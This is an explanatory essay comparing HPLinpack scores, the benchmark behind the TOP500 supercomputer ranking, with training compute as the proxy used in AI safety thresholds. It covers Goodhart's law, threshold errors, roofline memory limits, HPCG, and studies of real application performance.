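# HPLinpack as a Measure of Supercomputer Usefulness, and Training Compute as a Measure of AI Capability in Safety Thresholds

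## The two measures and what each is used to decide

HPLinpack, or HPL, is a program that measures how fast a supercomputer solves one very large set of linear equations. Its results determine the ranking in the TOP500, a list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers published twice a year since 1993. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. Several laws use it to decide which models need safety oversight. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which gives the developer extra duties.

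Both numbers are easy to measure, and people use them as proxies for something that is hard to measure. HPL is a proxy for how useful a machine will be to the scientists who run their programs on it. Training compute is a proxy for a model's capability, meaning what it can do, and beyond that for how much harm it could cause.

No published work seems to compare the two as proxies. The nearest precedents put them side by side for other reasons. Derek Jones, a blogger on software engineering, turned to the TOP500 when asking how to measure the computing used to train a model. The blog post *the singularity* compared the speed of El Capitan, then first on the list, with a large training run to show how big AI computing had become. Whether the two numbers mislead people in the same way is a separate question, and the comparison is an argument rather than an established finding.

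### HPLinpack and the TOP500

The benchmark began in an appendix to the 1979 users' guide for Linpack, a 1970s library of linear algebra routines. The appendix gave timings for one small problem on 23 computers so that readers could estimate how long their own problems would take. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls the benchmark "in some sense, an accident". According to TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark*, the list's editors adopted it because it was widely used and results existed for almost every relevant machine. The same page says that the score does not reflect a system's overall performance, "as no single number ever can".

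Each site may choose the size of its problem and tune its software, so an HPL score is the machine's best result on this task. The list shows it next to the machine's peak speed, which is the calculated speed if every arithmetic unit were always busy. LineShine, a Chinese machine that has led the list since June 2026, reached 2.198 exaflop/s on HPL (an exaflop/s is 10¹⁸ operations a second), about 80 percent of its peak (TOP500, *LineShine Debuts at No. 1*, 2026). On HPCG, a second benchmark where speed depends mostly on memory, LineShine reached 0.022 exaflop/s, or 1 percent of its HPL speed (TOP500, 2026).

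The ranking has no legal force, but it brings prestige and gives its editors a long run of consistent data. Meuer, Dongarra and Simon, three of the people behind the list, value the data for spotting trends in technology. The ranking is partial because it covers only machines whose owners submit a result. *Colossus versus El Capitan* puts the nominal peak speed of Colossus, an AI cluster, at more than twice that of El Capitan, which held first place at the time.

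### Training compute and compute thresholds

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts little by little as the model processes data. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations this process requires. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model or its developer.

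Training compute is a practical measure for regulators. Developers can estimate it before training starts, because they plan and budget large runs in advance. It is inexpensive to calculate, and an outside party, such as the company renting out the chips, can check it without seeing how the model works. Heim and Koessler list these advantages and add that compute tracks cost, so a threshold tends to spare small firms. Availability matters a good deal here, as it did with Linpack, but the first reason Heim and Koessler give is that training compute correlates with capability.

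### Operations, and operations per second

The two measures have confusingly similar units. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. Training compute is an amount of work, counted in FLOP, while HPL measures speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The units differ in the same way as kilometres and kilometres per hour. Writers confuse them often enough that *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) includes a warning in its definitions.

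Heim and Koessler give the example of an NVIDIA A100, an AI chip that can do up to 312 trillion operations a second. At full speed, it completes about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. At the same rate per chip, 10,000 of these chips would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 37 days. A system with 1,000 chips would be a tenth as fast and would need about a year to reach the same training compute.

An HPL run has a FLOP total as well, though nobody ranks machines by it. From the problem size that Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026) record for LineShine, the total comes to about 3.6 × 10²² FLOP, which at the machine's measured speed takes about four and a half hours. It would need 53 days at that speed to get to 10²⁵. (This is only a guide to size. HPL requires 64-bit arithmetic, while AI work often makes do with 16 bits or fewer, as TechRadar's *How do these snort your coffee numbers arise* explains, and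 a low-precision operation is much less work for a chip.)

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists eight proposals for international AI agreements. Two of them would ban training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and cap computing speed, one at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and the other at 10²⁰. A computer running at the higher cap would reach the FLOP limit in 116 days. At the lower cap it would take a little over three years, so the speed cap would constrain any run of ordinary length before the FLOP limit did.

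### A result and an ingredient

HPL measures what a machine achieved, while training compute measures what a developer put into a model, and this difference matters more than the difference in units. The HPL task is narrow, but a badly built machine will score badly on it. A developer who wastes half of a training run on useless data, however, ends up with the same compute count as one who wastes nothing.

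Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, imagines a team that judges athleticism by 100-metre times, which are only indirectly related to success in the team's own game. HPL is roughly like the 100-metre time, while training compute is more like the number of hours an athlete has practised.

The TOP500 rules widen this gap. Every entrant must solve the equations by a standard method with a fixed operation count, and methods that need fewer operations are excluded. Differences in score therefore come from the machine and how well its operators tuned it. No rule fixes how AI models are trained, and developers constantly look for better methods, which produce more capable models with the same training compute.

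Training compute is also a less direct measure of its target than HPLinpack is. Heim and Koessler write that compute correlates with loss (how badly a model predicts text), loss with capability, and capability with risk. Each correlation is imperfect, and they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". But a regulator can calculate training compute before the model exists by adding up the operations in the training plan, whereas HPLinpack can only be run on a finished machine and capability tests require a trained model.

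### How a proxy goes wrong

Manheim attributes the failures of metrics to poor alignment with the goal, cheating, and the continued use of measures that are no longer valid. Much the same division applies here, if cheating includes any change in behaviour that people make to affect the number.

A proxy may follow its target only loosely. Tall people are better at basketball on average, but, as Manheim points out, the best few players are unlikely to be the tallest. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) write this as M = G + noise, where M is the measure and G the goal. Selecting for a high M selects for both a high G and lucky noise, so the cases that pass will on average have a lower G than M. This happens with every inexact measure, even when nobody cheats.

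The relation between a proxy and its target can also change over time. Suppose a British law of 1985 had defined a high earner as anyone paid more than £20,000 a year. The same law would now cover most full-time workers. Something similar has happened to training compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its o1, which had extra training in reasoning and spent longer on each answer. With a small amount of extra compute, the score on a test of difficult science questions rose from 48 to 77 percent.

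People may also change their behavior in response to a measure. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once someone relies on them for control. *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* quotes Marilyn Strathern's popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, according to *Don’t follow the leader*, UK surgeons reportedly try to avoid the most complex operations now that public league tables show their success rates. A surgeon's figures can then improve while the patients who most need a good surgeon are worse off.

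Goodhart's law applies to the two measures in opposite directions. Supercomputer builders want a higher HPL score, and TOP500 encourages this, defending the single benchmark as "the easiest way to trigger competition between manufacturers, countries and sites". A developer facing a compute threshold has a reason to keep its compute figure low. Cohere, which trains AI models and so has a stake in the matter, warns in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) that developers might game thresholds instead of dealing with risks. Heim and Koessler reply that, with a given method, a developer who cuts compute also cuts capability, and so has a less risky model. That seems right for a developer who just stops a training run early, but it is much less reassuring about one who stays below the threshold and compensates with better data or a better method.

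### Putting things in order and drawing a line

A proxy used for ranking must get the order right, but its values can be far off. LineShine's HPCG speed is a hundredth of its HPL speed, yet it is first on both lists, so either list gives the same answer about which machine is fastest. But if a rule applied to machines able to run memory-limited programs at one exaflop/s, and an official used HPL to identify them, LineShine would be included despite falling short by a factor of 45.

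A proxy used for a threshold should put as few models as possible on the wrong side of the line. The order of models far above the line hardly matters, since the rule treats them all alike. With a reasonable proxy, most errors occur close to the line. If training compute misstates a model's capability by the equivalent of a factor of three, a model at 10²⁷ FLOP will still be on the correct side of a line at 10²⁵, but one at 2 × 10²⁵ could easily be misplaced. A fixed threshold can also drift. If better methods raise the capability of every new model equally, ranking those models by compute works as well as before, but the line now falls at a higher level of capability than intended.

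A threshold produces two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless case that the rule catches, and a false negative is a dangerous case that it misses. Both are unavoidable with an imperfect proxy. Scurich (2022), writing about algorithms for identifying dangerous people, notes that the dangerous and the harmless will overlap on any predictive index, however accurate. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, expect both errors from compute thresholds. Their example of a false negative is the small AI models that the Ukrainian military runs on modest hardware, which were trained with little compute. These models are false negatives if the rule is meant to control AI weapons, but not if it is meant for general-purpose models, because they are narrow targeting systems.

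Medical researchers have worked out the arithmetic for deciding when to act on an uncertain prediction. *Screening for Future Cardiovascular Disease Using Age Alone* considers age, a very crude proxy, and illustrates its terms with a cut-off that identifies 60 percent of people who will have heart disease or a stroke but also flags 20 percent of those who will not. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives illustrative costs for a disease: 95 for a missed case, 15 for a case found and treated, 5 for a needless intervention and 0 for a healthy person left alone. If p is the chance that someone is ill, the average cost is 15p + 5(1 − p) with intervention and 95p without it. Because a missed case is so much worse than a needless intervention, intervening has the lower average cost whenever p exceeds 5/85, or about 6 percent, even though someone at that level of risk is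 probably healthy.

The two examples can be combined, for 1,000 people:

| Policy | Total cost if 100 are ill | Total cost if 10 are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Intervene on no one | 9,500 | 950 |
| Use the cut-off | 5,600 | 1,460 |
| Intervene on everyone | 6,000 | 5,100 |

When 100 people are ill, using the cut-off costs the least, though only slightly less than treating everyone. When 10 are ill, it costs more than doing nothing, because nearly all the people it flags are healthy. If the intervention cost 1 instead of 5, the cut-off's cost in the second column would fall to 644, which is again the lowest.

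For AI models, nobody has reliable figures for the share that are dangerous or for the harm of missing one, which may be far more than 19 times the harm of a needless check. It is still true, as in the last step of the arithmetic, that a crude proxy is easier to justify when crossing the line has minor consequences. Heim and Koessler argue for the same principle. They would use a compute threshold as a first filter, which brings a model to the regulator's attention and requires tests, and would let the test results determine most of the safeguards. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likewise treats the threshold as a trigger for further scrutiny. The outright bans in *How to Catch a GPU* are harder to justify on this principle, because there a false positive stops a harmless project altogether.

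This also narrows the dispute between Heim and Koessler and the best-known critic of compute thresholds. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relation between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that thresholds as then written were likely to fail. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy and may get worse, but think it is good enough to decide which models deserve a closer look, provided that regulators keep adjusting the threshold. A false positive then means some extra testing and paperwork for a developer. A false negative is harder to correct, because a regulator that relies on the threshold alone has no reason to look at the models below it.

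## How HPLinpack works and why other programs run slower

How well HPL predicts the speed of other programs depends mostly on memory. A modern chip does arithmetic much faster than it can fetch numbers from memory, so a program gets near peak speed only if it uses each number many times after fetching it. HPL can do this because it solves a dense set of equations, which allows unusually heavy reuse. Many scientific programs reuse numbers far less, which slows some machines more than others.

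### Solving the equations

HPL solves Ax = b, where A is a matrix (a table of numbers) with n rows and n columns, b is a list of n known numbers, and x is a list of n unknowns. The program fills A with random numbers, so the solution has no practical use. The matrix is "dense", meaning that almost none of its entries are zero, so almost every unknown appears in every equation.

HPLinpack uses the elimination method that schoolchildren learn for two equations. To solve 2u + 3v = 13 and 4u + 2v = 14, the program first moves the second equation to the top because its coefficient of u is larger. Then it subtracts half of the top equation from the bottom one, which leaves 2v = 6. So v = 3, and the top equation gives u = 2.

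Moving the equation with the largest coefficient to the top is called partial pivoting. The program has to divide by that coefficient, and dividing by a very small one would magnify rounding errors. With n equations, it repeats the search and subtraction for each column in turn. It stores the multipliers (the "half" in the example) in a matrix L, whose entries above the diagonal are all zero, and the reduced equations in a matrix U, whose entries below the diagonal are all zero. L times U equals A with its rows reordered, which is why the method is called LU factorisation. Once it has L and U, the program finds the unknowns one at a time, as in the last step of the example.

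Nearly all the work is in the row subtractions. When eliminating a column leaves m rows and m columns remaining, the program must update m² entries, each with one multiplication and one subtraction, for a total of 2m² operations. Adding these up as m falls from n − 1 to 1 gives about 2n³/3. For n = 1,000, the exact sum is 665,667,000 and the formula gives 666,666,667. Finding the unknowns afterwards adds only about 2n² operations, which is negligible when n is in the millions.

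The HPL score is this operation count divided by the running time. The count comes from a formula, so nobody has to monitor what the chips did. The program also substitutes its answer back into the equations to check that the error is small enough.

### One run in numbers

Meuer and colleagues record a matrix with n = 37,647,359 for LineShine. Substituting this into 2n³/3 gives the earlier total of about 3.6 × 10²² operations, and dividing by the machine's HPL speed gives the run time of four and a half hours. El Capitan's operators chose a smaller matrix, with n = 24,768,000, and the same calculation gives a run time of about 93 minutes.

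A 64-bit number takes up 8 bytes, so LineShine's matrix occupied 8n² bytes, or 11.3 petabytes (a petabyte is 10¹⁵ bytes). The machine has 45,360 processor chips, so each chip's share was about 250 gigabytes. According to *TOP500 at ISC'26* (Cozma, 2026), each chip has 32 gigabytes of fast memory and 256 gigabytes of slower, ordinary memory. The operators therefore filled almost 90 percent of the machine's memory.

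A larger matrix gives the chips more operations to do for each number they have to store or send to one another, because doubling n takes four times as much memory but eight times as much arithmetic. If LineShine's operators arranged the chips in a square grid, about 213 by 213, and gave each chip a square piece of the matrix, each piece would have m = 177,000 rows and columns. To eliminate one column, a chip receives m multipliers and m entries of the top row over the network, 16m bytes in all, and does 2m² operations with them. That is m/8, or about 22,000, operations per byte received. Cozma gives the network speed as 800 gigabits a second per chip. At that speed, 600 operations per byte would be enough to keep the chip busy. The margin shrinks as the elimination proceeds and the pieces get smaller, but hardly any work is left by the time the margin is gone.

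Each chip in LineShine has 304 cores running at 1.55 billion cycles a second. The chip's quoted peak of 60.3 teraflop/s (a teraflop/s is 10¹² operations a second) works out at 128 operations per core per cycle. Multiplying that peak by the number of chips gives the machine's peak of 2.736 exaflop/s. TOP500 (2026) warns that it calculates peaks from the advertised clock rate and that some chips can run faster for a time, so percentages of peak are approximate.

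### The roofline bound

The arithmetic intensity of a program is the number of operations it does for each byte it moves between memory and the chip. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the chip can move per second. If a program does I operations per byte, and the chip moves B bytes a second and has a peak speed of P, then

speed ≤ the lower of P and B × I.

A chip with a peak of 60 teraflop/s and a bandwidth of 5 terabytes/s can run a program with an intensity of 1 at no more than 5 teraflop/s, however good the code is. At an intensity of 2 the limit is 10 teraflop/s, and at 12 or more it is the chip's peak. On a graph, the limit rises in a straight line and then goes flat, like the edge of a roof, so engineers call it the roofline. LineShine's chip has a bandwidth of 4 terabytes/s, so a program needs an intensity of about 15 to reach the chip's peak.

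HPL can reuse each matrix entry many times. It does 2n³/3 operations on a matrix of 8n² bytes, or n/12 operations per byte, which is about 3 million in LineShine's run. But the matrix is much too big for the cache, the small, very fast memory inside the processor, so a badly organised program would have to fetch the same entries repeatedly.

The elimination described above would do that. For each column, it reads every remaining entry (8 bytes), does two operations on it and writes it back (another 8 bytes). The intensity is 2/16, or one operation for every 8 bytes. At that intensity, LineShine's chip could do at most 0.5 teraflop/s, less than 1 percent of its peak.

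HPL avoids this by taking the columns in strips. It works out the eliminations for a strip of, say, 256 columns and then applies all 256 to the rest of the matrix in one pass. The program still reads and writes each remaining entry once per pass, but now does 512 operations on it instead of two. The intensity rises from 1/8 to 32, about twice what LineShine's chip needs, and the total number of operations is still 2n³/3. A wider strip raises the intensity further. (The strips themselves also cause some memory traffic, which matters little while the remaining matrix is large.)

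This lets HPL run efficiently even when much of its data is in slow memory. On LineShine, each chip held 250 gigabytes of the matrix, but only 32 fit in fast memory. The rest had to go in slower memory, and the machine still reached 80 percent of its peak speed.

Among the 19 fastest systems on the June 2026 list, HPL speed ranges from 45 percent of peak on Maximus-02, a commercial system in Buffalo, to 82 percent on Japan's Fugaku. The roofline is only an upper limit, and a program can also lose time while some chips work out a strip and others wait, or while the chips determine which equation to move to the top. Even so, HPL runs much closer to peak than programs that cannot reuse their data.

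### Why a sparse calculation is slower

In many scientific problems, the matrix is sparse, meaning that almost all its entries are zero. For example, a program that calculates how heat spreads through a block of metal may divide the block into small cells, and the temperature of each cell depends directly only on the cells next to it. HPCG, the second benchmark, solves equations of this kind on a three-dimensional grid. Each equation involves one grid point and its 26 neighbours, so a row of the matrix has at most 27 non-zero entries even when there are billions of unknowns.

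HPCG uses the conjugate gradient method rather than elimination, because elimination's subtractions would turn many of the zeros into nonzero numbers that the program would have to store. The method starts from a guess, calculates how far the guess is from satisfying the equations, works out a direction in which to correct it, takes a step in that direction and repeats. The program spends most of its time multiplying the sparse matrix by a list of numbers, or on steps that use memory in much the same way.

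To save space, the program stores only the non-zero entries. Each entry takes 8 bytes for its value and typically 4 bytes for its column number. The program multiplies the value by one number from the list and adds the result to a running total. It therefore does 2 operations for every 12 bytes, an intensity of 1/6 operations per byte.

The chip in the earlier example, with its 5 terabytes/s, can therefore do at most 5/6, or about 0.8 teraflop/s, on this step, which is 1.4 percent of its 60 teraflop/s peak. LineShine's chip is limited to 0.67 teraflop/s, or 1.1 percent of its peak. The actual limits are lower, because reading the list and writing the results also use memory bandwidth.

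Working in strips does not help here. The program uses each matrix entry for one multiplication and one addition per round, and the next round cannot start until the current one finishes, since its direction depends on the result. By then the cache has filled with other data, and the program must fetch the whole matrix again. A larger problem does not help either, because a full row of the matrix always takes 54 operations on 324 bytes, whereas in HPL the number of operations per byte grows with n.

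At 0.67 teraflop/s per chip, memory limits LineShine's 45,360 chips to about 30 petaflop/s on HPCG (a petaflop/s is 10¹⁵ operations a second). Its score is 22.0 petaflop/s, or 73 percent of that limit. To reach that score, each chip must have moved nearly 3 terabytes a second, which only the fast memory could supply. So LineShine comes almost as close to its memory limit on HPCG as to its arithmetic limit on HPL. Its HPCG speed is a hundredth of its HPL speed because the calculation cannot use most of the arithmetic units, and better software could not raise the score by much more than a third.

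### How much the ratio varies

The table lists five large machines in order of HPL speed, using TOP500's June 2026 figures. The November list has the same top ten, and Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026) shows no change in the November HPCG scores for LineShine, El Capitan and Fugaku.

| Machine | Peak (petaflop/s) | HPL (petaflop/s) | HPL ÷ peak | HPCG (petaflop/s) | HPCG ÷ HPL |
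|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2,736 | 2,198 | 80% | 22.00 | 1.00% |
| El Capitan | 2,821 | 1,809 | 64% | 17.41 | 0.96% |
| Frontier | 2,056 | 1,353 | 66% | 14.05 | 1.04% |
| Aurora | 1,980 | 1,012 | 51% | 5.61 | 0.55% |
| Fugaku | 537 | 442 | 82% | 16.00 | 3.62% |

A ranking only needs to put supercomputers in the right order, so the low percentages in the last column don't by themselves count against HPL, though people often quote them as if they did. If every supercomputer ran HPCG at exactly 1 percent of its HPL speed, both benchmarks would give the same ranking, and anyone could calculate a machine's HPCG speed by dividing its HPL speed by 100.

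The 1 percent rule is accurate to within 4 percent for LineShine, El Capitan and Frontier. It predicts 4.4 petaflop/s for Fugaku, which actually reaches 16.0, and 10.1 for Aurora, which reaches 5.6. These two machines rank in opposite order on the two benchmarks, since Aurora is 2.3 times as fast as Fugaku on HPL, while Fugaku is 2.9 times as fast as Aurora on HPCG. The ratio in the last column is therefore 6.5 times as high for Fugaku as for Aurora, the widest gap among the five machines.

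The figure of 6.5 probably exaggerates the difference between the machines. When Aurora's HPCG result first appeared in 2024, Intel said the run had used only 39 percent of the machine, and the score has not changed since. Without Aurora, the ratio varies by a factor of 3.8 among the other four, and almost all of that variation comes from Fugaku.

The roofline explains Fugaku's advantage. Each of its chips has about 1 terabyte/s of bandwidth and a peak of only 3.4 teraflop/s, so a program needs an intensity of little more than 3 to reach the peak. Fugaku's 158,976 chips have a combined bandwidth of about 160 petabytes/s, not far below LineShine's 181, although LineShine's peak is five times as high. LineShine's roofline is therefore only slightly higher than Fugaku's for programs with an intensity below 3, but five times as high for programs with an intensity above 15. No single score can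 show how much better one machine is than the other, because the difference depends on the program.

The differences are even larger on older machines. Cozma calls earlier Chinese supercomputers "LINPACK-special", and the description fits Sunway TaihuLight, which led the TOP500 in 2017. Its HPCG speed is 0.52 percent of its HPL speed, the lowest ratio among the 100 best HPCG results. The highest is 7.5 percent, on Japan's Earth Simulator, whose chips have a lot of bandwidth for their arithmetic speed. TaihuLight is more than nine times as fast as the Earth Simulator on HPL and ranks 27th on the TOP500, 162 places higher, but it is slower on HPCG, at 0.48 petaflop/s against 0.75.

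These ratios are the extremes in a list of 100 results, where the median is about 1.8 percent. Estimating HPCG scores as 1.8 percent of HPL scores gives an answer within a factor of two for 85 of the machines. That error is small compared with the range of HPL scores, since the fastest machine's score is more than 600 times the slowest one's. HPL therefore reliably distinguishes big machines from small ones, even for sparse problems, but it is a poor way to choose between two machines of similar size, which is the choice a laboratory with a fixed budget usually faces.

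The true spread across all supercomputers may be wider, because owners decide whether to submit an HPCG result, and those who expect a poor score have little reason to publish one. HPCG (2025), the benchmark's website, reported 129 entries that were also on the TOP500, just over a quarter of that list. Three of the ten fastest machines on HPL (JUPITER Booster, Eagle and HPC6) are missing from the June 2026 HPCG results.

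Some of the variation is unrelated to how the machines are built. Five systems on the June list use the same HPE Cray EX254n design with the same NVIDIA GH200 chips, but their ratios range from 0.84 percent for Alps in Switzerland to 1.57 percent for ExxonMobil's Discovery 6. A sixth, the South Korean system known in Chinese as 汉江 (Hanjiang), joined the list in November. Its ratio is 1.25 percent, based on the scores in 翁 (2026), *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*. The hardware is nearly identical, so the differences likely come from how much of the machine each site used, how well it tuned the software and how recently it ran the test.

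El Capitan's HPCG score is an example of an old result. In June 2025, insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) reported 1.742 exaflop/s on HPL and 17.41 petaflop/s on HPCG, a ratio of 1.00 percent. The HPL score has since risen to 1.809 exaflop/s while the HPCG score has not changed, so the ratio has fallen to 0.96 percent with no sign that the machine has become worse at sparse problems. Differences of this size, and perhaps any below a factor of two, are weak evidence about the machines themselves.

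### HPCG is also a proxy

HPCG is also an imperfect measure of a machine's usefulness, so the gap between its score and the HPL score is not simply an error in HPL. TOP500 describes HPCG as a measure of "data-intensive, real-world application patterns", but it runs one calculation on one kind of grid, and its intensity of 1/6 is close to the bottom of the range for scientific programs. On LineShine's chip, a program with an intensity of 3 could reach 12 teraflop/s, or 20 percent of peak, which is 18 times the limit for HPCG's sparse step.

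HPCG's rules lower its scores further. Its grid is perfectly regular, and most rows of its matrix contain the same 27 numbers. A scientist with such a problem could write those numbers into the program instead of fetching the matrix, which would save most of the memory traffic. HPCG forbids this shortcut because the benchmark stands in for irregular problems, where it would not work. The score therefore understates what a machine can do on regular grids.

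HPCG can also mislead, in the opposite direction from HPL. A group whose programs mostly multiply dense matrices would do better on Aurora than on Fugaku, even though Fugaku ranks higher on the HPCG list. The two benchmarks are best read as high and low estimates of a program's speed. Many programs fall between them, but some don't, because they are slowed by things neither benchmark tests, such as reading files or waiting for one long chain of steps to finish. Scientists have to run a particular program to find out where it falls.

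## What tests on real applications found

A laboratory often has to choose a supercomputer before the machine exists, so it has to predict how fast its programs will run rather than time them. Studies that compare HPL with real applications find it a poor predictor of their speed, though it has tracked the growth of computing speed over the decades quite well.

### Predicting a program's speed

Carrington, Laurenzano and colleagues (2005), in *How Well Can Simple Metrics Represent the Performance of HPC Applications?*, compared several ways of predicting how real applications would perform on various supercomputers. No single benchmark score predicted performance adequately. A weighted combination of scores also did poorly, even with the best weights they could find. A better method combined a trace of what each program does as it runs with the machine's measured speed on simple operations.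 Its predictions were about 80 percent accurate on average.

An invented example shows why weights may not help. Machine A does 100 trillion operations a second and moves 10 trillion bytes a second. Machine B does 50 trillion operations and moves 20 trillion bytes. One program needs 10¹⁷ operations and 10¹⁵ bytes, while another needs 10¹⁶ of each. If the times for arithmetic and memory add up, the first program takes 1,100 seconds on A and 2,050 on B, and the second takes 1,100 on A and 700 on B. A weighted average with fixed weights gives each machine a single score, so it must put the same machine ahead for both programs. The tracing method can get both right because it in effect weights the measurements differently for each program.

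An average error of around 20 percent is small enough to tell A from B here, but too large for choosing between two machines that differ by 10 percent.

Nichols, Movsesyan and colleagues, in *Predicting Cross-Architecture Performance of Parallel Programs*, also start from the observation that different tasks suit different hardware. They collected data from about 11,000 runs of 20 scientific programs on four machines at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, two of which have graphics chips. Predicting a run time in hours is difficult, so they predict how long a program will take on one machine relative to another, which is enough for someone deciding where to run it.

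### Real programs beside HPL

In *HPC Benchmarking*, Radulovic, Asifuzzaman and colleagues ran seven scientific programs and HPL on MareNostrum 3, a supercomputer in Barcelona. The seven programs come from a suite that European laboratories use to compare and buy machines. Counters in the chips recorded how much arithmetic each program did and how much data it moved. The table gives the results for the smallest run of each program, as a share of the highest speeds the chips could sustain in simple tests.

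| Program | Field | Arithmetic speed | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPL | Benchmark | 81% | 26% |
| CP2K | Chemistry | 51% | 38% |
| Quantum Espresso | Chemistry | 24% | 74% |
| BQCD | Particle physics | 17% | 82% |
| GENE | Plasma physics | 10% | 63% |
| NEMO | Oceans | 4% | 86% |
| GADGET | Astronomy | 3% | 37% |
| ALYA | Mechanics | 2% | 47% |

HPL's arithmetic speed was 1.6 times that of CP2K and about 40 times that of ALYA. With a range that wide, no single discount, such as dividing the HPL score by ten, would predict the speeds of all seven programs. These figures come from one machine, so they cannot show whether HPL ranks machines in the wrong order.

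Memory explains much of the table but not all of it. GADGET used only 3 percent of the available arithmetic speed and 37 percent of the bandwidth, so on average neither limited it. ALYA's averages were similar, but it spent 55 percent of its computing time using more than 80 percent of the bandwidth, so faster memory would probably help it a good deal. The number of processor cores also mattered. When NEMO ran on 1,024 cores instead of 512, its share of the available arithmetic speed fell from 4 percent to 0.6 percent. Programs generally spend more of their time passing messages as the number of cores grows, so even one program on one machine has no single speed for a benchmark to predict.

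Leland, Rajan and colleagues (2016), in *Performance, Efficiency, and Effectiveness of Supercomputers*, a report from Sandia National Laboratories, found low percentages elsewhere too. Five carefully tuned programs on Blue Waters, a machine at the University of Illinois, reached between 5 and 20 percent of peak speed, with an average of nearly 15. Three climate and weather programs at another American centre stayed below 5 percent. The report calls Linpack "a poor predictor of performance on modern applications" and considers HPCG a much better one. (Michael Heroux, one of its authors, also helped to design HPCG.)

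Leland and colleagues do not regard the low percentages as waste, however. A program can do less arithmetic per second and still finish sooner, if its method needs less arithmetic in total. The work in HPL's elimination method grows as n³, where n is the number of unknowns. Multigrid, a method that solves coarse and fine versions of the same problem, needs work that grows only as n. With a million unknowns, the difference is a factor of 10¹². A multigrid program running at 1 percent of peak would therefore finish roughly ten billion times sooner than elimination at 90 percent, if constant factors are ignored. (Multigrid works only for some kinds of equations.)

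Leland and colleagues estimate that, in some important fields, better methods have sped up calculations about as much as better hardware has. HPL cannot measure any of that improvement because its rules fix the method.

### Where HPL did track progress

In *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (2015), TOP500 editors Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues compared the highest HPL score on each November list from 1993 to 2014 with the speed of that year's Gordon Bell Prize winner. The prize is an annual award for outstanding scientific programs on large computers. The HPL scores grew by a factor of 1.89 a year and the winners' speeds by 1.85. On average, the winner ran at 50 percent of the top HPL score.

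They also report a correlation of 0.99 between the logarithms of the two series. This is less impressive than it sounds, because both series grew more than 200,000-fold, and almost any two quantities that grow so much over the same years will be closely correlated. Individual years fit much less well. In 2002 and 2003, Japan's Earth Simulator headed the list with 35.86 teraflop/s. On that machine, the 2002 winner, an atmosphere simulation, reached 26.58 teraflop/s, and the 2003 winner, an earthquake simulation, reached 5 teraflop/s.

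The similar growth rates are better evidence. If builders had steadily improved HPL scores without helping applications, the two series would have moved apart. At the fitted rates, HPL scores grew about 1.6 times as much as the winners' performance over 21 years, a tiny difference compared with the growth in both. But prize-winning programs are exceptional, and teams can spend 6 to 12 months preparing an entry, so the gap could be much wider for ordinary programs.

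Leland and colleagues found that engineering programs at Los Alamos and Sandia ran almost ten times as fast, on average, on a new machine as on its predecessor, which was about four years older. Strohmaier and colleagues found that the HPL speed of the last machine on the TOP500 list grew by a factor of 1.91 a year before 2008 and 1.55 afterwards. Over four years, HPL speed would grow about 13-fold at the earlier rate and 6-fold at the later one, so the applications' gain lies between the two. The comparison is rough, partly because the tenfold figure allows for the larger problems that scientists usually run on larger machines.

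HPL can predict application performance poorly and still track progress, because an error of the same proportion on every machine cancels out when machines are compared or ranked. Leland and colleagues report that programs' efficiency did stay roughly constant from one generation to the next. This reasoning fails when a new machine has a very different balance of arithmetic and memory.

### Did the score change what people bought?

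If buyers chose machines by HPL score alone, they would favour fast arithmetic over fast memory and networks. In *Introduction to the HPCChallenge Benchmark Suite*, Dongarra and Luszczek (2004) warned that HPL made cheap clusters of standard parts look more cost-effective than more sophisticated machines. Jack Dongarra is himself an editor of the TOP500 list.

*Introduction to the HPC Challenge Benchmark Suite* (Luszczek, Dongarra and colleagues, 2005) reports results for two systems with similar HPL scores but very different network performance. A 256-process IBM system scored 654 gigaflop/s on HPL (a gigaflop/s is 10⁹ operations a second), and a 60-processor Cray X1 scored 578. In a test where all the processors exchanged data at the same time in random order, the Cray's network could carry 107 bytes for every thousand operations of HPL speed, compared with 1.8 for the IBM's. A buyer with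 only the HPL scores would have ranked the IBM slightly higher, even for programs that constantly pass data between processors.

It is harder to establish whether buyers made this mistake. American laboratories bought many clusters in the 1990s, and *DARPA's HPCS Program*, by Dongarra, Graybill and colleagues, records the complaints that followed. In 2000, a Defense Department task force concluded that machines made from commodity parts did not meet the needs of codebreakers. A survey the next year found that the clusters also delayed scientists' work, because they were hard to program and ran the most demanding applications very slowly. In July 2001, DARPA, the US military's research agency, approved a programme to develop more productive machines.

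Both the purchases and the dissatisfaction are documented. But Dongarra, Graybill and colleagues attribute the spread of clusters to the rapid improvement of ordinary processors, and they cite no purchase made for the sake of an HPL score.

Politicians and officials may have reacted to the ranking itself in 2002. That year the Earth Simulator took first place with about five times the HPL speed of the previous leader, an American machine, and Dongarra compared the shock to that of Sputnik. The next federal budget called for a national plan for high-end computing. But the Earth Simulator had also done well on real applications. In November 2002, its users had won three of the five Gordon Bell prizes, and a climate simulation had run at 66 percent of the machine's peak, when American commodity systems reached 10 percent or less. Because the ranking and the application results both showed the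 Earth Simulator ahead, it is impossible to say which one the government responded to.

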